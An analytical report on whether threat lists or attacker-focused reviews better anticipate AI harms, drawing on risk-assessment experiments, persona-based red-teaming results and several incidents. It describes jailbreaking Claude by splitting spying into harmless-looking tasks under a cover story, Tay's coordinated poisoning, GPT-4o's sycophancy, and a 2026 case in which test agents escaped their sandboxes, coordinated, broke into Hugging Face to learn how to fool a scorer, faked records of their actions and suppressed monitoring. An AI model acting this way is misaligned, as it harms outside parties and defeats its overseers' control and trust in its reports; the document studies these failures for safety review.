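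How the list is organized also matters. *Designing Decision Aids to Promote the Development of Expertise* describes two experiments, one with 115 senior accounting students and one with 78 master's students. Novices whose aid followed the way experts organize their knowledge assessed complex fraud risks more like experts than novices with other aids did. An AI developer could apply this with fairly little effort by grouping its risks the way experienced investigators think about them.

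Other researchers compared checklists with stories, each a one-page account of the main facts of an actual SEC case. In *Fraud Risk Assessment*, Bierstaker, Hanes Downey and colleagues (2022) summarize two such experiments, which they published in 2018 as *Effects of Stories and Checklist Decision Aids on Knowledge Structure Development*. In the first, novices read either stories or checklists, and those who read stories came to organize their knowledge of fraud more like experts. In the second, auditors who read stories made judgments closer to those of experts than auditors with checklists did. One of the four largest accounting firms took part in the research and changed its fraud training as a result.

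A story resembles a persona combined with an attack route. It may help because it keeps the facts together with the person who connects them, while a checklist presents the same facts without that person. But these stories described frauds that investigators had already caught. Reading about one scheme may help an auditor recognize similar ones, and the experiments don't test how she would handle a scheme unlike any in the stories.

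### Catalogues for experts and beginners

The clearest result in favor of lists comes from air traffic management. In *Security Risk Assessment Methods*, Labunets (2016) had 15 professionals from Italian companies in the field spend two days assessing the security of a new way of operating. Only some of them had a catalogue of threats and defenses. Two specialists in air traffic security then graded each person's work on a scale with a top grade of 5 (excellent).

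| Participants | Number | Average grade for threats | Average grade for defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security experts with a catalogue | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Security experts without one | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Other professionals with a catalogue | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The difference between the two groups of experts was statistically significant for both threats and defenses. For threats, the p-value was 0.02, which means that a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if catalogues made no difference. With groups of four and five, this type of test can't produce a value much lower than that, so nearly every expert with a catalogue must have done better than nearly every expert without one. The catalogue may also have brought the other professionals close to the level of experts without one, but the groups were too small to establish that.

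The experts' large gain is surprising because in interviews they were less enthusiastic about catalogues than the beginners were. They found the entries generic and preferred to think for themselves first, then use the catalogue to catch anything they had forgotten. Beginners valued it as a place to start. One participant, who had no catalogue, watched others get lost in the general one and come up with the same few threats each time.

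Labunets also ran an experiment with 18 students in nine pairs. Five pairs had a 155-page catalogue for air traffic, and four had a general one of about 2,500 pages with an index. Their average grades for threats were 3.33 and 3.08 respectively, so the shorter, specialized catalogue had no clear advantage. The students still found the specialized catalogue more useful, so asking reviewers what they think of a tool is a poor substitute for measuring their results with it.

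Results from studies this small can fail to replicate. Mbaka and Tuma recount that Labunets and colleagues found students identified threats better with a diagram-based method than with a text-based one, but when the researchers repeated the experiment, the two methods produced results of equivalent quality. The catalogue result and most of the results in favor of thinking like an attacker deserve the same caution.

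### Personas in AI red teaming

*PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports a comparison on AI systems themselves. It starts from RainbowPlus, an automated red-teaming method that rewrites a harmful request to fit a risk category and an attack style, such as deliberate misspelling. PersonaTeaming adds a character, either an experienced red teamer or an ordinary user, and rewrites the request as that person might put it.

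The researchers tested the methods on six models. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that got a harmful answer, and the diversity of the prompts, which is higher when they share less wording.

| Method | Average success rate | Average diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Categories and styles only | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| With red-team personas made to suit each request | 22.3% | 0.632 |

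One fixed persona, a "historical revisionist" who moved the request to an earlier period of history, had a still higher success rate of 25.7%. But using the same red-team persona every time tended to make the prompts more alike. Fixed personas of ordinary users did not consistently raise the success rate, so adding a persona is not enough by itself. It seems to help if the persona knows how to attack a model.

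*PersonaTeaming* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, gives examples of how a persona changes the attack. For a request about discrimination, RainbowPlus produced a prompt about misrepresenting authoritative sources, which failed against the target model. Prompts shaped by the personas of a political strategist and a stay-at-home mother succeeded. These are selected examples, but the paper's broader tests also support using personas. Generated red-team personas worked well alone and best when combined with RainbowPlus's categories and styles.

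This is good evidence that an attacker's point of view can find new routes to harms already on a list. Every attack began with a listed category, so the experiment provides no evidence about unlisted harms. The diversity measure wouldn't reveal them either, because two prompts with no words in common can ask for the same thing, while the landlord's sixty reports would score very low for diversity and still send the crew to his street. The personas also attack one at a time, so the experiment doesn't test what they could do together.

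### Threats outside the answer key

Many of these experiments use experts' answers as the standard, but experts can miss threats too. In the Software Engineering Institute's study, some methods led teams to report many types of threat that were not in the professionals' set. Mead comments that these may be false alarms or just unusual. They are the study's most important answers for anyone interested in novel attacks, but comparing them with the professionals' set can't show which are real threats.

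Scandariato and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting a threat as correct only if it clearly matched an entry in STRIDE's catalogue. A realistic threat missing from the catalogue would have counted as a mistake. This is reasonable for measuring how well students apply STRIDE, but it means the study can't show whether they would have found more threats without it.

Suppose two teams review the city's chatbot, and the researchers have an answer key with 20 threats. The first team reports ten threats, all of them in the key. The second reports eight from the key, two real threats that the key lacks (the landlord and the crowd with the rating buttons), and three ideas that make no sense. Scored against the key, the first team has found 50% of the threats and made no errors, while the second has found 40%, and five of its 13 answers count as wrong. If the researchers examine the extra answers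 and accept the two real ones, each team has found ten of 22 known threats, and only the second has found any that were missing from the key.

Researchers can reduce this bias by having judges assess each unexpected answer on its merits, since judges can often recognize a good attack they wouldn't have thought of. The graders in Labunets's experiment read whole assessments, and one called the best assessment excellent because only its author had raised a threat specific to air traffic, the loss of safe distance between aircraft. But judges have blind spots too. For example, someone who has only tested single conversations might dismiss forty polite streetlight reports as trivial.

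Some of these findings apply to AI reviews better than others. The fault-tree experiments concern how people read an incomplete list, and there is no obvious reason they would read a list of AI risks differently. The auditing results should apply in part, since auditors also look for people who adapt, but they look for known kinds of fraud in company accounts. The STRIDE results are the hardest to apply, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't draw a diagram of the systems that customers will connect to it.

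A direct test would give two sets of similarly skilled teams the same AI system and the same amount of time. One set would work from a threat list and the other from attackers' goals and resources. Judges would then assess every threat without knowing which approach had produced it. The system would need to be vulnerable to both single-user and coordinated attacks, so that the researchers could compare which attacks of each kind the two approaches missed.

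Such a test would have to be much larger than the experiments above. Suppose 20% of the teams with a list would think of the ratings crowd, and 40% of the teams that start from attackers would. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 82 teams for each method. The Software Engineering Institute had between 13 and 23. A test with many different attacks could use fewer teams, and researchers could take realistic attacks from past incidents, provided that the participants hadn't already read about them.

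## What had reviewers overlooked in past AI incidents?

Only one of four well-known incidents clearly involved a crowd attack that reviewers had not considered. That was in 2016, when users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. The other three were an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, a spying campaign that used Anthropic's model Claude, and sexualized images of real people made by xAI's chatbot Grok.

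| Case | Was the harm listed? | Had reviewers tested the route? | Had they considered the actor? | Did coordination matter? | Would an adversary model have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Probably | No | Apparently not | Yes, for part of the attack | Probably |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Yes, but with no release test | No | There was no attacker | No | Probably not |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, among AI agents | Perhaps |
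| Grok images, 2025–26 | Yes, widely | Unknown | Unknown, but the actors were ordinary users | Hardly | It wasn't needed |

Outsiders have to infer many of these answers from what companies and their employees said afterward, because the reviewers' full lists aren't public.

### Tay and the crowd from 4chan

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps in March 2016. The bot imitated a teenager and picked up new language from the people who talked to it. Microsoft's apology, archived by the AI Incident Database, says the company had done a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. The stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience, which is how a company tests a product for its customers. Microsoft also had a reassuring precedent in XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft bot that 40 million people in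 China were using without trouble, according to CNNMoney.

A few hours after Tay launched, somebody posted a link to it on the message board 4chan and urged users to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) describes the two features they exploited, a "repeat after me" command that made Tay post whatever a user typed and an ability to learn that led it to produce similar abuse unprompted. For example, when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay gave an answer about Hitler. Tay tweeted more than 95,000 times in 16 hours before Microsoft suspended it.

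Microsoft said it had prepared for many types of abuse of its chatbot Tay but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Racist abuse can hardly have been a new harm to its reviewers, since chatbot filters presumably exist to stop such things. The route to that harm was new, and the actor probably was too. CNNMoney noted that Microsoft had filtered Tay's initial data, but apparently not what Tay learned later.

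One user acting alone could make Tay repeat a slur, so a tester with an ordinary threat list could have found that weakness in a single conversation. Coordination mattered more for what Tay learned. Reviewers can now find the attack in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. In its account, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, users coordinated to exploit the feedback loop and skewed Tay's data by repeating offensive language.

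MIT Technology Review (2016) reviewed the suggested fixes for Tay, which were a list of terms to avoid, a rule against learning from a single user, a ban on using newly learned material in public, and a human moderator. The single-user rule would have failed because many 4chan users acted together, just as a daily limit on ratings fails to protect the city's chatbot from a crowd. Keeping new material out of public tweets would have stopped the learned abuse however many people had taught it. The magazine correctly noted that none of these fixes addressed the root problem, Tay's lack of understanding, but Microsoft could have kept the abuse off Twitter without solving that problem.

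Microsoft responded with what was in effect a longer list. Its next bot, Zo, refused to discuss contentious subjects such as politics and religion, and left the conversation if the user persisted. Zo stayed on social networks until 2019.

Many critics thought Microsoft should have expected a crowd of users to attack Tay. Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom online mobs had often targeted, tweeted that designers who don't ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed. There were precedents for both parts of the attack. Fortune (2016) noted that a year earlier, Gawker Media had got a Coca-Cola bot to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf*. NDTV described a 2014 game called Bot or Not?, whose bot learned from its conversations and went wrong after the game became popular on Reddit. But the game's maker revealed this only after Tay's launch, so Microsoft's reviewers may have had no way to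 know about it.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, have a better claim to foresight, because in 2008 and 2011 they had written about the dangers of software that learns. They accept that Microsoft may not have anticipated this particular risk, but argue that it should have expected Tay to behave in unanticipated ways. This is sound advice about safeguards, but it would not have led a tester to try the "repeat after me" command.

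Miller and colleagues recommend human monitoring, at least for the first 24 hours, which they believe would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public. People would have had to approve each tweet before it appeared. Tay averaged about 100 tweets a minute, so if each took five seconds to check, the work would have required eight or nine people reading without a break, which Microsoft could surely have afforded.

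Microsoft would probably have reached the same conclusion with an adversary model. Its reviewers only had to consider bored forum users looking for amusement, who were easy to anticipate by 2016.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please the user at the expense of everything else. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When somebody jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

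OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the review that the update had passed:

- Automated tests covered skills such as math and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness.
- Experts spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks".
- Safety tests could block the release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.
- A small number of ordinary users tried the update, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users.

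None of these steps included a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI researchers were working on related problems. But their work had not become part of the release process.

The model may have done well in the user trial because it was sycophantic. The trial measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. The training had a similar weakness. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's users had presumably rated it honestly, unlike the crowd that made the city's fictional chatbot go wrong by abusing its rating buttons.

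OpenAI had also tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It suspects that they did the damage in combination. But separate testing can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before release and didn't measure what had gone wrong.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the experts thought the model "felt" slightly off, but maintains that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a different account. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found that the new version felt off and was too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they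 are right, reviewers had identified the problem as sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway because users liked it and came back more often. OpenAI has since called the release the wrong decision.

A review that started by asking who would want to attack ChatGPT, and why, might well have missed this too, because nobody attacked it. A longer list of threats would have worked better. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic developed a test for it in 2022. Imagining a vulnerable user instead of an attacker might also have helped. OpenAI employees had worried about such users since 2020, when people were growing attached to companions on Replika, an app that used the company's technology.

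OpenAI's monitoring after release had much the same gap. Its investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update can't account for most of these cases, since it was live for only a few days and the crises extended over months. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the version the company restored was also too sycophantic.

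OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to let testers' judgment block a launch even when the metrics are good. The promise may matter more than the new tests, because it also applies to problems that have no test yet. Sycophancy is now hard to overlook. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on it in June 2026.

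### An espionage campaign in small pieces

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

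Claude's training should have made it refuse. The attackers got around this by posing as employees of a security firm testing defenses, and by dividing the operation into small technical tasks for groups of Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers' own software kept track of the whole operation, so no agent needed to know what it was contributing to. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. At its peak the system sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second", and corrected it the next day.) Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

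The harm was familiar, since cyberattacks are a standard entry in AI safety frameworks. The method was less familiar, but researchers knew its main element. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had already shown that an adversary could use a strong model's harmless-looking answers. That summer, Anthropic had also reported on an earlier intruder who used its models but directed the work himself. The company had expected such abilities to grow but was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale.

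This was a coordinated attack, although the participants were copies of one model working for one group. A test that judged each request separately would have flagged little. The sustained activity eventually exposed the attackers, which suggests that safeguards should assess requests together. Anthropic said it was developing early detection systems for autonomous attacks and new ways to investigate large, distributed ones.

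An adversary model might have helped here. A reviewer who asked how a spy agency would use a model that refuses to spy could have thought of two old espionage techniques, using a cover story and dividing up the work. The reviewer could then have given each of several AI agents one harmless-looking piece and checked whether any safeguard detected the overall operation. However, Anthropic's account does not cover its pre-release tests, so its reviewers may have done exactly this. They may also have foreseen the attack and accepted the risk, since honest security testers send many of the same requests. Anthropic justifies releasing such models by arguing that defenders need the same abilities.

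### Grok's images of real people

In the winter of 2025–26, users of Grok turned ordinary photographs of real people into sexualized images without their consent. Many lists of AI harms already included this one. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, an October 2025 study of AI incidents, Hoffmann notes that the AI Incident Database contained dozens of incidents involving nonconsensual intimate images, overwhelmingly of women and girls. She writes that neither the problem nor the technology was new, because image generators had existed since about 2017, and reports that cases surged after "nudify" apps became widely available.

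Safety frameworks generally leave this harm out because it falls far below their thresholds for catastrophe, so a developer has to catch it with the longer list of everyday harms. The MLCommons benchmark already had categories for sexual content, sex-related crimes and privacy in 2024, but it tested written answers, not pictures.

Coordination hardly mattered either. Users may have copied the idea from each other, and their numbers made the damage much worse, but each image was harmful by itself. A tester with one account, one photograph and one request could have found the problem in a minute, without a theory about attackers.

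So the Grok case looks like a failure to act rather than a failure to foresee. If xAI's reviewers had considered such images, the company either did too little to prevent them or accepted the risk. If they hadn't, they overlooked a harm already in the public record, and a better list would have been enough to fix that. Hoffmann describes a spectrum of intent from unforeseeable consequences to obviously intentional harm, with negligence and "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm" in between. She points out that outsiders usually can't judge the middle cases with certainty because they can't see how a company made its decisions.

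### Six mechanisms of harm

Four famous cases are a small and unusual sample. Hoffmann drew on more than 200 incidents to identify six mechanisms by which AI leads to harm, three intentional and three unintentional. She then checked the scheme against a random sample of 200 incidents.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | A developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that "undress" people in photographs |
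| Misuse (intentional) | A user does harm against the developer's wishes | 4chan users faked celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
| Attacks on AI systems (intentional) | An attacker makes a system misbehave | Users got past ChatGPT's safeguards soon after its release |
| AI failures (unintentional) | A system makes errors or gives biased results | An Arkansas program miscalculated home care for more than 19% of recipients |
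| Failures of human oversight (unintentional) | People don't catch a system's errors | Software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious, and staff declared more than half of those tests invalid |
| Integration harm (unintentional) | A system works as intended but does damage in its setting | Gunshot detectors sent Chicago police on so many calls that they responded more slowly to other emergencies |

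AI failures were by far the most common mechanism, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents, and most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms. Such incidents usually involve no attacker, which makes the GPT-4o update a more typical case than Tay. A review that modeled only adversaries would have been little help in preventing them.

Hoffmann also found that harm was only weakly related to how capable a model was. Many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems, such as the Arkansas program. This finding counts somewhat against threat lists made up of dangerous capabilities, but those lists are meant for catastrophes that have not happened yet and therefore can't appear in an incident database.

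The proportions may be skewed because the database depends on journalists and so contains too many attention-grabbing incidents. Hoffmann suspects that it underrepresents integration harm compared with deliberate misuse. Correcting for that would lower the share of incidents involving attackers even further, but quiet coordinated attacks are probably underrepresented too. The sample also can't show how many incidents involved a novel attack, because her mechanisms describe how the harm came about, not what reviewers had considered beforehand.

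### Hindsight

Once people know that something happened, they tend to overestimate how easy it was to predict. Tay's critics knew which of its many features had failed, but Microsoft's reviewers had to choose which features to examine and which of the people who might misuse them to consider.

A warning given before a release is better evidence than criticism afterward, but a single warning is still hard to judge on its own. OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the April update, and they were right. It would help to know how often they had been uneasy about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but its account doesn't cover how the testers felt about the others.

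Suppose one update in 20 is bad, and testers feel uneasy about four-fifths of the bad ones and a fifth of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they will have doubts about 4 of the 5 bad ones and 19 of the 95 good ones. A company that acted on every doubt would hold back nearly five good updates for each bad one. After a scandal, people remember the doubt that proved correct and forget the 19 false alarms. Acting on every doubt might still be sensible, since a company can usually delay a chatbot's new personality by a week without much harm.

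### Selection

Incident records include attacks that reviews missed but not those they helped prevent, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from them. If a reviewer thinks of an attack and the developer blocks it, there is no incident to report.

It can even make a good list look bad. Suppose two cities run the same chatbot, and each faces 200 attacks in a year: 180 by routes on a standard threat list and 20 by other routes. The first city uses the list, and its safeguards stop 95% of the listed attacks, so 9 of those succeed, along with all 20 of the others. The second city has no list and no safeguards, so all 200 attacks succeed.

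| | Incidents | Incidents by unlisted routes |
|---|---|---|
| City with a list | 29 | 20 (69%) |
| City without one | 200 | 20 (10%) |

The first city's list prevented 171 attacks, but a researcher who saw only the incident reports might conclude that it failed, because most of the incidents came from threats that weren't on it. If a list works well against the threats it contains, unlisted attacks should make up a high share of the incidents that remain. The first city does have a gap, since it stopped none of the 20 unlisted attacks, but the percentage alone doesn't show how large the gap is.

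The four cases are also a selective sample because, like the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026, they were conspicuous enough for journalists or the companies themselves to investigate. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an explanation, and each had an interest in making its own oversight look good.

To estimate the share of threats that reviewers missed, researchers would need a record of the incidents, each developer's threat list from release day, and a record of the attacks that its safeguards stopped. Developers have some of these stopped attacks in their logs, but the logs can't include attackers who saw that a route was closed and never tried it.

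## What did reviewers fail to foresee in the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had apparently not expected agents in separate tests to find each other and work together. But some of its staff had seen agents do this weeks earlier, so people disagree about whether the company failed to foresee the attack or failed to act on warnings.

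Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For METR's report, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

### From a note to a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that OpenAI uses in its pre-release reviews. In each task, an agent has to use a particular software weakness to retrieve a secret string called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but could install software from an internal store shared with other agents.

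The trouble had started during training on May 12, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the store became a message board. By May 26, agents were reaching the internet through the store, and a month later they had taken administrator control of it. On July 4 their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed on July 7.

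Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt store went online. On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task started a new message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

The agents that did were fairly well organized. One became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test but would give the rest useful information.

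On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to Hugging Face, the agents accessed five customer datasets.

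When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role, on July 21, it thought the agents had wanted the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated scorer. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed this scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

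OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some agents that called the attack unethical and stayed out. One agent recognized that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, then carried on when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

### Tasks that nobody had solved

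The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Agents have little reason to look for help with tasks they can do. When a task is impossible, they can only give up or cheat, and OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up. Agents that spent more effort on reasoning were also more likely to join the board, so task difficulty and run length probably both played a part.

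The test unintentionally gave the agents their motive. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and METR reports that they estimated this for 30–40% of the target programs. Given that warning, a reviewer could have asked what a very persistent agent would do with a task it couldn't finish.

### Assumptions that failed

OpenAI's testers assumed that separate runs would stay separate. Each agent had its own sandbox, but the shared store connected them, even across runs at different times. Wiping the message board erased the messages, but OpenAI had trained the main model during the weeks the first board existed, and the model may have learned during that training that such boards were useful. On July 19, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the store.

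The testers also treated the model only as something to study, although it could act on its surroundings. OpenAI had software that monitored agents' written reasoning but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI switches off the filters that block hacking requests so that it can measure a model's full ability, but this doesn't justify leaving out a monitor that only observes. The agents also tampered with the evidence. METR found at least 96 records, out of about 1,300, in which an agent had faked the result of one of its own actions. The agents were testing, on a small scale, a way to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw no sign that they wanted to deceive people.

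A third assumption was that engineers could judge weaknesses one at a time. A few users' exposed credentials may look like a minor problem, and so may a flaw in an internal software store. The agents combined several such weaknesses across different companies' systems. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several groups of servers. OpenAI had the same difficulty in early July, when its security team closed the route it had discovered and the agents found another. Testing prompts or accounts one at a time also misses combinations, though here the combination included both the flaws and the agents using them.

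OpenAI had considered that a model might try to make unauthorized connections to the outside, since its controls were meant to prevent them. It had not foreseen the route, which depended on flaws that even the store's developer hadn't known about. It had foreseen the actor only in part, because it had planned for an agent that reached for the internet, but its technical report describes the coordination between agents as "unexpected".

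The intrusion happened during the testing stage of a review. A threat list normally covers what people might do with a model after its release, and the decision on release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's changes to its threat models

OpenAI concludes that organizations should stop assuming that a sophisticated cyberattack needs constant human direction, proceeds one step at a time, or is limited by what its human operators can track and coordinate. A threat model should include agents that keep working across tasks, share discoveries and try many routes at once. OpenAI expects that criminals and other attackers will soon deliberately use groups of such agents.

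It concludes that each security goal needs at least two independent safeguards, so that a single flaw can't defeat them all. It also concludes that companies should keep attacking their own systems with AI agents, because a change that looks unrelated to security can open a gap at any time.

OpenAI has made changes of its own:

- High-risk tests now run behind two separate layers of network isolation.
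- Software monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the best-known model in the incident, in all training and tests where they use tools.
- When a severe alert arrives, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
- A new set of rules for escalating incidents will include unauthorized coordination between agents or between runs.

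The last change sensibly uses the incident to add an entry to a list. This should help staff recognize another message board, but it may not help if the next group of agents does something different. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one and plans audits to look for kinds of misbehavior that its existing tests don't cover.

The plan relies heavily on monitoring, which agents may also attack. The state attorney general noted that OpenAI also disclosed in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

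### Unforeseen or ignored?

On one reading, reviewers failed to imagine this kind of attack. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. If so, no list of past attacks could have included it, and reviewers would have had to infer it from the agents' goals and access. In Planned Obsolescence's personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators describes the attack as a major warning shot. An expert's surprise is some evidence that the attack was hard to predict, although its scale could also surprise an expert who had expected a smaller attack.

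On the other reading, OpenAI had ample warning, but the response and ordinary security failed. Most of the evidence for this reading comes from OpenAI's own timeline.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using both |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board and to get around the network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
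| July 5 | After the crash, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the store | They rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about, and tests resumed two days later |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual use of the store's credentials | Responders stopped the tests, and the next day OpenAI linked them to Hugging Face |

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or its significance. So others in the company had information that these leaders needed but had not received. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

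Outside security specialists were harsher. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the research firm IANS, faculty member Jake Williams argues that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the store but didn't add enough monitoring to catch them doing it again. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit thinks OpenAI lacked controls that could have prevented the incident.

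Both groups have reasons to favor their reading. A company looks better if the event was unprecedented, while consultants who know the outcome can easily pick out the alerts that mattered. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. METR's investigation can't settle the question either, because it concentrated on July 7 to 13 and didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

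The two readings fit different periods. In early May, a coordinated group of agents was probably a novel actor to OpenAI's reviewers. By June 27, responders had found the message board and identified which test the agents came from, so such a group was no longer novel. The July break-in was therefore not strictly a failure to foresee the threat, even if nobody had imagined it on that scale.

The second reading better explains why the break-in happened in July, but the first may explain why competent people saw the signs and carried on. An ExploitGym agent is supposed to attack software, so when an alert shows one doing so, the responder has to decide whether it is working on its task or has gone beyond it. A threat model that included cooperating agents would have made the message board look more serious. IANS recommends deciding in advance which unexpected behavior counts as an incident,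 and comparing activity across runs.

OpenAI could also have prevented much of the damage without predicting any coordination. On May 8, four days before the first note, a single agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the store. A reviewer who asked what one persistent agent could access, as the city's reviewer asked about the landlord, would have quickly thought of the store. She might not have found its unknown flaws, but she could have given each test its own copy or ensured that even a compromised store had no path to the internet.

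OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI used what it learned in its investigation to make its monitors better at recognizing these types of behavior, so they may not catch an unfamiliar attack as early.

### A research model without its safeguards

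About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things, and both traits contributed to the incident. The case therefore doesn't show that OpenAI approved a product it should have held back.

The remaining 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which has been publicly released, though the version in these tests lacked some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. One Sol agent repeated an attack that let it run commands on a Hugging Face server, and others copied private data.

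OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. Running the model with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. But the expected number of attempts also depends on the number of agents, so a hundredfold reduction would be cancelled out if customers ran a hundred times as many agents on similarly frustrating tasks. Customers' agents would find it harder to work together, though, because they don't normally share a software store.

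OpenAI also expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. People who run those models can leave the safeguards off on purpose.

METR's findings also need some caution. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR caught several errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that the agents had misled it. OpenAI could also redact confidential information, although METR reports that, except where noted in its text, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

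### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

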